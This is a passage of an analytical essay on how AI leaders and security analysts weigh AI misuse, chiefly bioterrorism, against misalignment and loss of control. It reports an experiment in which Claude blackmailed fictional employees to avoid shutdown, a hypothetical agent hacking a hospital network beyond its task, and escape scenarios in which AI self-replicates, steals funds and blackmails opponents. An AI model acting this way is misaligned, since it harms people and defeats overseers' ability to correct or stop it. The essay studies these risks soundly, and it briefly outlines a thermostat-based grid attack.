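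The forecast is hard to judge. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that attackers had already used AI models, though not in biology. The lack of a biological attack doesn't refute him, because he was predicting what AI could do without safeguards, and Anthropic and some other companies have added them. By then he thought models were approaching the knowledge needed for the whole process, or might already have reached it. If he is right, the forecast was about on time. In another interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he said the underlying technology had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take "a year or two", which is a wide margin for a forecast of two to three years.

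### Motive and ability

The second section of Amodei's January 2026 essay explains why he expects more knowledgeable chatbots to lead to more deaths. He starts from a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy published 25 years earlier. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, but that newer technologies such as genetics would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Amodei concludes from this that large-scale destruction requires both a motive and the ability to carry it out. For example, a disturbed loner can commit a school shooting but probably can't release a plague.

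He then suggests that the ability and the motive to make a biological weapon tend not to occur in the same person. Someone able to make one probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a great deal to lose. There are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. But neither used a disease that spreads from person to person. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo nerve gas attack, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. Its member Seiichi Endo, whom Amodei mistakenly calls the cult's leader, failed despite having trained in virology at Kyoto University.

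Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is some evidence against this. Amodei answers in a footnote that if attacks are difficult, only capable people will succeed, even if most people with the motive are not capable. That would explain why successful attackers are well educated, but the answer would be weaker if people who tried and failed turned out to be just as educated.

Amodei's argument holds even without the negative correlation he describes between the ability to make a biological weapon and the motive to use one. In an invented example, 10,000 people have the ability and one person in a million has the motive. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI then gives the ability to 100 million people, that number rises to 100. If experts are ten times less likely than other people to want mass murder, the number starts at 0.001 and rises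 more steeply, but still reaches about 100. So the danger comes mainly from how many people gain the ability, and the negative correlation only lowers the estimated risk before AI.

Amodei expects AI to spread the ability to make biological weapons by giving patient, interactive help. He compares it to technical support that talks someone with no computer skills through a complicated repair, except that the help would continue for weeks or months. He is much less concerned about single dangerous facts, so he is unimpressed when someone gets a model to reveal one. With such help, the "disturbed loner" would have a virologist's skill without a virologist's reasons for restraint. AI might also enable people who already have the expertise to do more damage.

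Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. He worries about the risk over several years and across millions of people, because even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". If it does, he thinks casualties could run into the millions or more.

Biological attacks worry Amodei most because the attacker has the advantage. A contagious disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to quickly detect it and organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Much of the damage is done before they can respond. Cyberattacks are less likely to kill people, and Amodei sees at least some hope that defenders can keep up with them. Like Barak, he wants to invest in early detection and rapid vaccines, but he expects them to be of limited help and thinks prevention will have to be the main defence until the technology improves.

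Amodei also discusses a biological risk that could kill far more than millions of people. In 2024 a group of scientists warned about "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. Other organisms might be unable to break them down, and in the worst case mirror life could destroy all life on earth. The scientists thought someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei worries that AI far more capable than today's could shorten that time. This is the only part of his case about terrorism and biology in which misuse would clearly threaten human extinction. It is also the most speculative part, because it depends on AI that does not exist yet and on unsettled biology.

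### The objections he considers

Amodei thinks most sceptics have underestimated how fast the technology improves. In 2023 they said everything an attacker could learn from a model was already on Google. He replies that this was never true of the practical know-how, and that by the end of that year models clearly provided information for some steps that Google did not. Sceptics then said models offered theory but no real help with acquiring a weapon. In response, he cites Anthropic's mid-2025 testing, which suggested AI might already be doubling or tripling an attacker's likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

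His reply to the claim about Google is convincing, since a list of facts is a poor substitute for someone who can explain what went wrong. The mid-2025 figure is harder to interpret because he doesn't give the original chance in the essay, and tripling a chance of one in a million still leaves a very small chance. AI advice also doesn't remove the practical obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor stress. Amodei believes that materials have become much easier to get and that good enough coaching can replace much of the training. The main factual question in the dispute is probably whether coaching can do that for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

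Another objection is that society could stop attackers without putting safeguards on AI models, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Amodei supports mandatory screening but notes that the US had no federal rule requiring it. In a study at MIT, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He concludes that screening can complement safeguards on AI models but can't replace them.

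The MIT result shows that screening was weak, but it doesn't show how well a compulsory system would work. Safeguards on models also have gaps, some of which Amodei describes. Anthropic runs a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons, which adds close to 5% to the cost of running some models. A competitor can save that money by not using such a program. In 2023 he also warned the Senate that bad actors could steal a model or adapt an open one. If open models trail the best ones by only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, a company's safeguards may not keep a given ability from attackers for long. Screening works the same way whichever model the attacker used. These gaps suggest that screening deserves more weight than Amodei gives it, though safeguards on models can still be useful because a few months could matter a great deal.

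Amodei thinks the best objection, though he says he has rarely heard it, is that people may simply not want to carry out a biological attack. Such an attack is reasonably likely to infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and has little in common with many violent people's military fantasies. It would also take months of work, for which most disturbed people probably lack the patience. Amodei grants all this but calls it "very flimsy protection". He argues that motives can change and that ideological terrorists are often willing to put in a lot of time and effort, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. Advances in biology might also make it possible to target people of a particular ancestry, which would create a new motive.

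This reply weakens Amodei's argument more than he admits. His argument depends on the very large number of people who would gain the ability, most of whom are not patient or organised, but his reply about patience relies on disciplined terrorist groups, which are far fewer. In the invented example above, AI left about 100 people with both motive and ability. If each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of carrying out a major attack, the chance of at least one attack within five years is 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 39%. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year, it is about 0.5%. Amodei's conclusion that there is "a serious risk" therefore depends on this annual probability, which he doesn't estimate and nobody knows well.

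Aum Shinrikyo, however, had the patience and motive to attempt a biological attack, and did so. It failed because it lacked expertise and resources, and AI might provide the expertise. One such group in recent decades is enough to justify precautions, though a risk can't be calculated from a single case.

Amodei observes in a further footnote that mass murderers copy each other, which makes the estimate even less certain. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following two decades, though no change in technology explains the shift. The calculation above treats potential attackers as independent. If they copy each other, biological attacks could remain unattractive for decades, and then one widely reported attempt could prompt several more.

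### How the essay orders the risks

In the essay, Amodei discusses five groups of risks in this order: the autonomy of AI systems, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption and indirect effects. He never says that he ranks them by severity. He calls biology his greatest worry only among means of destruction, and only after assuming that the autonomy problem has been solved.

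In his one clear comparison between groups of risks, Amodei ranks the seizure of power above destruction, which includes biological terrorism, the danger he is best known for warning about. He explains in a footnote that the strongest actors are the most dangerous when it comes to seizing power, because they have to overcome everyone else. Where attack is easier than defence, even weak actors can cause destruction, and there are many more of them. The rest of the section suggests why he worries more about the seizure of power. A government with powerful AI might dominate other countries as well as its own people, who would have no comparable AI to resist with. Amodei lists the possible culprits in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies.

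Amodei rejects one particular argument for expecting misalignment, which is that gaining power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power and will eventually take it from people. He replies that this treats AI as if it single-mindedly pursued one goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from. He therefore denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".

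The words "from first principles" leave open the possibility that experiments could show misalignment is likely. Amodei describes several worrying experiments, including one in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. He finds it plausible that some of the odd behaviour AI systems develop will be persistent and destructive, and he says that a "country of geniuses" that chose to take over the world would have a fairly good chance of succeeding. He calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability" but gives no figure for it or for a biological attack. Near the start of the essay, he warns that he does not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". The essay does not compare the likelihood of misuse and misalignment, so it is not evidence that Amodei thinks misuse is more likely.

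The essay's conclusion doesn't rank the risks overall either. Amodei writes mostly about how the remedies conflict. Taking time to make AI safe could let autocracies catch up, and the tools that democracies need against autocracies could create tyranny at home. An overreaction to terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. He is most intimidated by the number of risks and the need to deal with all of them at once.

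Press coverage made the essay look more like a ranking of dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published alongside the essay in January 2026, quotes the sentence about biology under the heading of a rising terror threat but omits the assumption that comes before it. In the column's list of warnings, misalignment appears only in an item about the temptation for AI companies to hide problems, which mentions the blackmail experiment.

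In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later in 2026 but before he called for a slowdown in September, Amodei wrote that serious risks from hacking were already here, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". This was much the same order as in 2023, but he no longer used it to set priorities for testing. He proposed that the law require independent tests of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. In 2023, a test for loss of control had been something regulators could add to the tests for misuse. Under the new proposal, it would be compulsory, and the government could block a model that failed it.

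## Other technology leaders: Hassabis, Altman, Suleyman and Gates

Press reports have also attributed rankings of AI misuse and misalignment to other technology leaders, who mostly did not make them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates have all warned about bad actors using AI, but only Altman has clearly put misuse ahead of losing control of AI. He did so twice, both times in unprepared answers to audience questions.

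### Hassabis names both dangers

Hassabis spoke about misuse at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he asked how anyone could stop bad actors from using a general-purpose technology for harm. He expected companies to build powerful agents because businesses and scientists would find them more useful, but pointed out that they would also be more powerful "in the wrong hands". He didn't compare misuse with misalignment, and most of the interview was about competition, which he thought made it harder to keep AI safe, and how unlikely governments were to agree on rules.

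Four months later, Hassabis gave CNN the interview that people most often cite as a ranking of his worries. The headline, *Google's DeepMind CEO says there are bigger risks to worry about* than AI taking jobs, compares those worries only with unemployment. The reporters, Eadicicco and Stewart, wrote that he was "most concerned" about the misuse of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that broadly matches human abilities, but the remarks they quote are weaker. Hassabis called restricting bad actors' access to powerful systems "one big thing". He also named a second risk, a lack of guardrails to keep autonomous AI under control, and called both "important, challenging ones".

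By 2026 Hassabis was talking mainly about the race between AI companies. In a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), he described a prisoner's dilemma in which a company that takes longer to make its model safe loses ground to one that simply releases it. He would have preferred to build AGI in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if that took ten years longer. This kind of competition worsens the dangers of both misuse and misalignment, because a hurried company is more likely to release a model that people can abuse or whose goals it has not examined.

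At Stanford, Hassabis also criticised some of his peers for being far too certain. He said leading scientists would "definitely" not agree on a short list of the checks that AI needs, because the science isn't settled. That view gives him good reason not to rank the dangers, and he doesn't rank them in these interviews. He emphasises misuse, but usually mentions loss of control as well.

### Altman puts misuse ahead of machines that refuse to be switched off

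In January 2023, an audience member at an event held by the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC asked Altman for his best and worst cases for AI. He said the worst was "lights out for all of us". According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he then said he was "more worried about an accidental misuse case in the short term", began to describe someone getting hold of a very powerful system, and broke off to say that it was not as if the AI would wake up and decide to be evil. In the same answer, he said the importance of safety and alignment work was impossible to overstate.

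PC Gamer's *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out'* combined Altman's separate remarks about the worst case and about misuse. He had given no cause for the worst case, and he described misuse as the more immediate worry. His phrase "accidental misuse" is also puzzling, since misuse is normally deliberate. He may have meant a person who does far more damage than intended, but he didn't finish the sentence.

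One reader of the transcript agreed with Altman that misuse would do more of the harm in the short term, but thought that period might be quite short. The reader also doubted that most people would consider the harm from misuse comparable to, say, a 3% risk of death within ten years. The two categories can also overlap. If a thief steals a model from OpenAI and runs it recklessly, the company could call the result misuse, even if it became catastrophic only because the model was misaligned.

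Altman gave a fuller answer at a conference on bank regulation in July 2025, when an audience member asked what kept him up at night. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records three categories of worry. In the first, a "bad guy" gets superintelligence before the rest of the world has a version powerful enough to defend against it. His example was a US adversary using it to design a biological weapon, bring down the power grid or empty people's bank accounts. The second was loss of control, as in a science-fiction film where the machine refuses to be turned off. He called this "less of a concern to me than the first category", but said it would be very grave if it happened.

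This is an explicit ranking. Altman did not name a measure or give probabilities, but he seems to have meant likelihood, because he conceded how severe loss of control would be. His reason may partly be a view he gave earlier in the session, when he said he was "very much in the tool camp" and thought people too easily saw AI as a creature. He also mentioned the work that companies put into alignment. However, the distinction between tools and creatures does little to support his ranking, because the research firm's agent could break into a hospital's network to meet a deadline without any wish to live or morality of its own.

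Altman's first category also depends on two conditions. Somebody must have learned to make a superintelligent system obey, which is the assumption that Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Amodei. The attacker must also be well ahead of defenders, so the danger should shrink as they catch up. Altman did not say how long he expected the attacker's lead to last.

The third category complicates the ranking. In this category, AI models "accidentally take over the world" because people come to depend on advice they can no longer understand. Altman illustrated this with chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, until the programs became so good that the human only made the play worse. Altman remembered this period as two or three months, but it lasted for years. He imagined a US president who cannot do better than follow a future ChatGPT's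 recommendations but does not understand them. Even if each decision to follow the advice were right, society would have handed over much of its power to decide. Altman already saw a small version of this in young people who told him they could not make any decision without consulting ChatGPT.

In this scenario people lose control even though nobody means any harm and the AI system does not resist anyone. It is closest to what Shah and colleagues call a structural risk. Altman ranked misuse above an AI that fights back, but he did not say whether this scenario, which he called "quite scary", worried him more or less than misuse. A few months later, the show notes to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* described him as more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about intentional takeover. That suggests he had at least come to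 worry more about a gradual surrender of control than about an AI that fights back.

### Suleyman and the problem of containment

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and joined Microsoft in 2024. His book *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, argues that useful technologies become cheaper and easier to use, and that commercial and national rivalry makes their spread very hard to stop. Suleyman expects this to happen with AI and synthetic biology, until small groups can do damage that once required a state. This resembles Amodei's argument about motive and ability, but Suleyman is more interested in whether a society can prevent the spread at all, which he calls containment. He warns that a lack of containment may lead to catastrophe, while the surveillance needed to enforce it could produce a dystopia.

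His remedies address more than misuse. Gates reviewed the book, and BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The ‘Three Main Risks’* quotes his description of an agenda that runs from an emergency off switch for AI systems to new global treaties. An off switch would do little against a terrorist who has his own copy of a model, but it would matter a great deal if a system stopped obeying its operators. Gates wondered whether the world could carry out the whole agenda in time.

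In November 2025 Suleyman wrote an essay for Microsoft on what he called humanist superintelligence. By then he was using "containment" mainly to mean controlling the AI system itself. He argued that nobody had a reassuring answer to how to control something that is more capable than people and keeps improving, and he wanted developers to build limited systems for particular problems, such as those in medicine. His book is best read as emphasising misuse, and the essay moves towards loss of control, but neither ranks the two dangers.

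### Gates and the danger he thought was distant

Gates has changed his position more than the other three. In March 2023, in *The Age of AI has Begun*, he mentioned "the threat posed by humans armed with AI" and then the possibility that AI systems would run out of control. He thought the risk of losing control was real but "no more urgent today" than before the recent advances, because he expected superintelligent AI in a decade or a century. This compares that risk with the same risk a few months earlier, so it doesn't rank it against misuse. He thought superintelligent AI would probably be able to set its own goals, and wrote that the questions this raised would become more pressing.

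That July Gates published a second essay, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. TIME listed the five risks he discussed as deepfakes and misinformation, cyberattacks, job losses, bias and fabricated answers, and harm to students' learning. Gates opened the essay by asking what would happen if a future AI wanted to get rid of people, and he called this a fair question that deserved to be taken seriously, although Fortune (2023) reported that he was dismissing the fear that AI could destroy humanity. He argued that societies had managed the dangers of earlier inventions.

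Gates's annual letter of January 2026 contains the sentence that most resembles a ranking. *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he recalled his 2015 talk about the world's lack of preparation for a pandemic, then wrote that an even greater risk than a natural pandemic was that a non-government group would use open source AI tools to design a biological weapon. GeekWire summarised this as his "top AI concern", but Gates was comparing the risk with natural disease, not misalignment. The letter named two problems with AI, bad actors and job losses, but not loss of control. This omission is weak evidence of a ranking, and Gates soon explained it.

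In August 2026 Gates published an essay of nearly 6,000 words calling for AI to become the world's top priority. According to *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026), he listed three main risks: permanent job loss, criminals with new abilities (including bioterrorists), and harm to children's development. In an abridged version, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, the second category is headed "AI will empower people (and perhaps AIs) to do more harm". It covers low-skilled criminals, hackers who were gaining abilities faster than defenders could fix their software, governments that could kill with autonomous weapons or manipulate public opinion, and AI systems that already sometimes act in ways their designers did not intend.

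Gates was blunter about control in interviews. He told GeekWire that the AI industry had once named points at which it would stop and think, such as making it easier to build a biological weapon or losing control of the technology, and that it was now crossing every one of them. He had expected loss of control in particular to be "many years from now". He cited Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, who had warned that advanced models might work against the people who built them. In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), Gates described the risks from hacking, biology, human relationships and AI control as "all like flashing either yellow or red".

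Gates had paid less attention to loss of control because he thought it was far away. When he stopped believing that, he ranked it alongside the other risks, which is consistent with timing having been his reason. He opposed a pause in AI development in 2023, according to *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026), but later said he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he did not expect anyone to produce one. None of his statements ranks misuse above misalignment, and the August essay ranks jobs as the first concern.

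### Do these warnings serve the companies that make them?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies warn about danger for commercial reasons. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture the regulation of AI. These critics fear that a frightened government will demand licences and security that only rich companies can afford, and will forbid the release of open-weight models, which compete with the products those companies sell. Meta had a commercial interest too, because it was publishing its models openly. Two years after LeCun's accusation, David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, made a similar charge against Anthropic.

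The charge matters here because warnings about misuse are more useful than warnings about misalignment to a company that wants to hold back open models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't see who is using them or take them back, so warnings about terrorists using chatbots are also arguments against publishing. Warnings about misalignment help the leading companies less, since the most capable systems would probably be the most dangerous, and those companies build them.

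Hassabis told CNBC at the time that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said. Gates has replied that the industry stays quiet mostly because of money. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said that people who understand AI are very worried in private, and that executives tell each other not to say so while they are trying to raise "the next trillion dollars". This is secondhand, but Gates is well placed to hear what executives say in private. Hassabis, however, suggested at Stanford that some of his peers might have "ulterior motives" for their messages, such as raising money. Both men could be right, because a founder may want investors to think that AI will be immensely powerful without wanting the public to think that it should be stopped.

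Checking whether the rules a speaker asks for would burden him at all is more useful than examining his motive, because we can't tell from his motive whether AI helps people make biological weapons.

Altman's record is the most awkward. In January 2023 he hoped that access to AI would become "super democratized". Later that year he proposed a licensing agency for powerful models, but in 2025 he told the Senate that he opposed such requirements. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* describes this reversal with some scorn. Each policy plausibly suited OpenAI at the time. But Altman kept warning about misuse after he stopped calling for licences, and OpenAI released open-weight models of its own soon after the Federal Reserve conference, which counts against the idea that his warnings were only meant to shut out open competitors. The warnings may help the company in another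 way, because if the great danger is that an adversary gets superintelligence first, an American company has a strong reason to build it quickly. The Guardian's *OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job categories will disappear* (2025) noted that Altman spoke of hostile nations while presenting his company as indispensable. By April 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting the opposite complaint from critics, who called OpenAI's policy proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

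Hassabis's position fits Google's interest fairly well. He told Axios that Google was a "huge proponent" of open source, but warned that its spread makes it harder to stop bad actors. Google publishes some of its smaller models and keeps its strongest ones closed. He also wants fast-moving regulation, "probably informed by the leading labs", which would give those companies influence over their own rules. But his record on openness is better than this suggests. DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predicted structures for 200 million proteins, which he thought could have been hugely valuable as a private asset. At Stanford he also spoke warmly about the public getting access to nearly the best AI within a few months.

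Suleyman's case for containment would favour companies that keep their models on their own servers, as his start-up Inflection AI did when he wrote the book and as Microsoft largely does now.

Gates has the least obvious interest of the four. He left Microsoft's board in 2020, and although he still has deep financial ties to the technology industry, he says the profits go to his foundation, according to CTV News. He rejects self-regulation and wants a tax on the use of AI, which would cost Microsoft money. He would also require monitoring of any model able to design new molecules, whether it is free or commercial. He accepts that such a rule would have to stop companies from copying a model and removing the monitoring. But anyone can remove it from an open-weight model, and a rule would not deter a person planning mass murder. In practice, the requirement would probably stop anyone from publishing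 such a model's weights, which would benefit companies that keep their models closed, whatever Gates intends.

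## National security analysts and officials

Most national security analysts have no AI model to sell, so their warnings attract less suspicion than those of company heads, but their training probably does more to shape their view of AI. They usually break a threat down into an actor who intends harm, the capability to inflict it and an opportunity to act, and then ask what a new technology adds. This method leads them quickly to AI misuse, because they already track hostile states and terrorist groups. But none of the analysts discussed below says outright that misuse is a greater danger than misalignment, and the most ambitious of their strategies treats loss of control as a separate threat.

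### A threat needs an actor

In a hypothetical example, an analyst estimates that a terrorist group has a 1 in 10 chance of wanting to release a disease, a 1 in 100 chance of being able to make one if it wants to, and a 1 in 2 chance of releasing it once it is made. Multiplying these gives a 0.05% chance of a release. If AI raises the group's chance of being able to make the disease to 1 in 10, the chance of a release rises to 0.5%, and the analyst can report that AI has made the group ten times as dangerous.

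The same calculation is hard to start for misalignment, because nobody has information about the intentions of an AI system that doesn't exist yet. An analyst who enters zero for intent, because no agency knows of an AI system that intends to kill people, gets a result of zero however capable AI becomes. Entering even 1 in 100 would give a very different result. Evidence for such a figure would have to come from laboratory tests of AI models, which intelligence agencies have little experience judging.

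The method can mislead analysts about misuse too. A disturbed loner of the kind Amodei worries about may have no record until he acts. After an attack, analysts looking for the enemy responsible could blame the wrong one. If the research firm's AI agent shut down a hospital's network to get at its data, the break-in would look like the work of a criminal or a foreign government, and a government that blamed a rival might retaliate.

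Governments take another approach to danger at nuclear plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens. They ask what could go wrong and how bad it would be, whether or not anyone wants it to happen. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would apply this approach to AI. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear hazards into categories. Developers of more dangerous models would need stronger safeguards, which independent examiners stationed inside the companies would check. These examiners could rate loss of control without first identifying an enemy.

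### Matheny, CNAS and Schmidt

Jason Matheny, president of RAND and former director of the US intelligence community's advanced research agency, testified to a US Senate committee on 8 March 2023. RAND is a research organisation that ran research centres for the US government. In his testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) named new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons as grave challenges for which the country was unprepared. He also pointed out that China and Russia were developing military AI.

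Matheny argued that these threats are hard to handle because AI lacks the signs that intelligence agencies usually rely on to tell whether a use is malicious, whether harm was intended or accidental, and who was responsible. Satellite photographs can reveal a missile base, but a terrorist asking a chatbot about viruses may look just like a student. Matheny wanted the agencies to collect far more information on companies and government bodies working on AI in adversary states. He also suggested tracking where the most powerful computing hardware goes and what people use it for.

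At a hearing recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a senator asked Matheny how AI affects cybersecurity. He replied that people had noticed that chatbots could write poems, but that their ability to write software might matter more for security. He thought it quite possible that many more people would become able to carry out attacks that only governments could manage at the time. He said the same tools would help defenders, but he did not know whether defenders would keep up. In another answer, he advised particular caution about publishing language models that people could misuse.

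Six weeks later, another Senate panel asked Matheny what kept him up at night. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) named new cyber weapons and bioweapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses". He thought they would most likely come from a model that an adversary had stolen from the United States or built with American technology. He did not rank misuse against loss of control. Altman, asked much the same question two years later, put misuse first and loss of control second. In his March testimony, Matheny came closest to discussing misalignment when he recommended that federal agencies buy only AI systems with safeguards against "misbehaving due to accidents or adversaries".

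*AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quoted Amodei's 2023 forecast and similar warnings from Kamala Harris and Rishi Sunak, and examined whether they were true. States, above all the Soviet Union, had run large bioweapons programmes, but CNAS thought a large attack by a state unlikely in the near term because such weapons are unwieldy and imprecise and can infect the attacker's own troops. Terrorists and apocalyptic groups had repeatedly tried to use biological weapons and mostly failed, because the work is so difficult.

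AI could change all three parts of such a threat. It could increase capability by helping people work out why an experiment failed, which CNAS considered especially worrying. Automated "cloud labs" run experiments for paying customers, and not all of these labs screen orders, so they could give an opportunity to an attacker who has no laboratory or trained staff. AI might even change states' intent, because a weapon that harmed only people in a particular region or of a particular ancestry would remove much of their reason for restraint, though CNAS called this speculative.

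In 2024 CNAS found that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been marginal. It called any attempt to predict exactly when this would change "a fool's errand" and instead chose four developments for governments to watch:

- how well AI models give instructions for advanced experiments
- how far automated laboratories reduce the need for skill
- research on why some people are genetically more susceptible to a disease
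- progress in precisely engineering viruses

MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, proposed indicators to help officials spot the misuse of AI in biology.

The CNAS report also has some evidence on the hardest question in Amodei's argument, whether anyone able to carry out a biological attack would want to. Jeff Alstott of RAND, a former National Security Council official, told the Senate in September 2023 that classified records described "fairly recent close-ish calls" in which people outside government tried to use biological weapons on a strategic scale. If he is right, Aum Shinrikyo is not the only group with the motive. But the public can't check how close those calls were or whether a chatbot would have helped the people involved.

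CNAS ranked some dangers within biology but did not compare biological misuse with loss of control of AI. It said the most pressing concern connected with AI was help for terrorists and other non-state groups, and that policymakers had long underrated accidents by well-meaning scientists. Its concern about accidents shows that security analysts can take a danger seriously without a hostile actor, as loss of control would be, once there are past cases to study.

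Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired a US national commission on AI and security, on which Matheny also served. In a February 2025 interview, reported in the BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'*, he said that "North Korea, or Iran, or even Russia" could adopt AI fast enough to do real harm, for example with a biological weapon. He also described an "Osama Bin Laden" scenario, in which an evil person takes over some aspect of modern life and uses it to hurt innocent people. He supported American limits on exports of advanced chips, and he wanted governments to oversee AI companies without regulating them too heavily.

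Of Schmidt's two examples, a new Bin Laden is the better example of a threat that AI would change. The US State Department already has concerns about the biological weapons capabilities of all three countries he named, so AI would probably add less to their abilities than to those of a group starting from nothing. The three countries also have the reasons for restraint that CNAS described. A new Bin Laden might lack both a weapons programme and that restraint.

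He told the BBC that his real fears were "not the ones that most people talk about", explaining only that he meant extreme risks. He did not mention loss of control in the remarks that the BBC quoted, so they don't show that he dismissed the risk of rogue AI. He discussed loss of control at length a month later.

### *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and other rogue actors, and AI systems that escape control. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and was the lead author of the 2023 overview that sorted AI risks by cause. Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers and worked for the US military, so the paper has a commercial connection.

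Its remedies largely follow the logic of threat assessment. Deterrence is meant to restrain the intent of the great powers. If one state races to build an AI system that could dominate the others, its rivals threaten to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by striking its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Terrorists' intent is much harder to deter, so they would limit terrorists' capability by tracking advanced chips to prevent smuggling, protecting the most powerful models from theft, and having companies detect and block malicious requests.

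Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. Barak hopes AI agents will install the software updates that hospitals and city halls neglect. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many power and water systems cannot stop running for an update, or depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. An AI agent might write the missing fix, but somebody would still have to interrupt the water supply to install it. They also describe how a hacker could attack the power grid without access to a power station, by making large numbers of digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes. The surges would burn out transformers that can take years to replace.

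Hendrycks and his co-authors call loss of control the "least understood" of the three threats but think it could permanently undermine national security. It could happen in three ways. Companies and armies could hand over one decision after another to AI because competitors who did so were faster, until they could no longer switch the systems off without ruin. A single person could release a powerful AI agent with no safeguards and tell it to survive and spread. Or AI systems could begin to do AI research by themselves, faster than people could supervise.

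In the second route, misuse leads to loss of control. The paper compares the escaped agent to a rogue state. North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and a capable AI system might do the same, then use the money to run copies of itself in scattered data centres and blackmail its opponents. Security analysts know how to assess a rogue state, so the comparison helps them with this route. It doesn't help with the first route, in which nobody attacks anyone and each decision seems sensible when a manager or general makes it.

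Hendrycks and colleagues are most alarmed about automated AI research. They describe a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Developers could not safely test the later stages in advance, because a large enough test might itself go wrong. If people start such a process at full speed with the best existing safeguards, they write, losing control is "highly likely and the default". Although that forecast applies only to a process started in this way, it makes it very hard to count Schmidt among those who put misuse first.

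Governments' tolerance for risk also matters. Before the first atomic test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest tolerable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI, because falling behind a rival would seem worse. The threat from a hostile state would thus increase the risk from misalignment. An analyst who assessed only the threat from that state could easily miss this effect and recommend developing AI faster.

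One advantage of mutual sabotage is that a government need not decide which danger is greater. It has reason to stop a rival's project both because the rival may dominate everyone if the project succeeds and because the project threatens everyone if it escapes control. The paper's plan to control chips is harder to defend. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats advanced chips as AI's equivalent of uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no comparable bottleneck. Chip controls would probably do more to slow a state that wants to train a leading model than to stop a terrorist who downloads a published one, since running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

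### Later work by the think tanks

RAND went on to study misuse by states as well as by small groups. Jim Mitre, a RAND researcher, testified to the Senate in March 2025 about AI that surpasses human abilities. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his warning that it might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". His example was a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not launch one in return. The attacker might be any government that got the technology first, including one that analysts do not regard as an enemy today.

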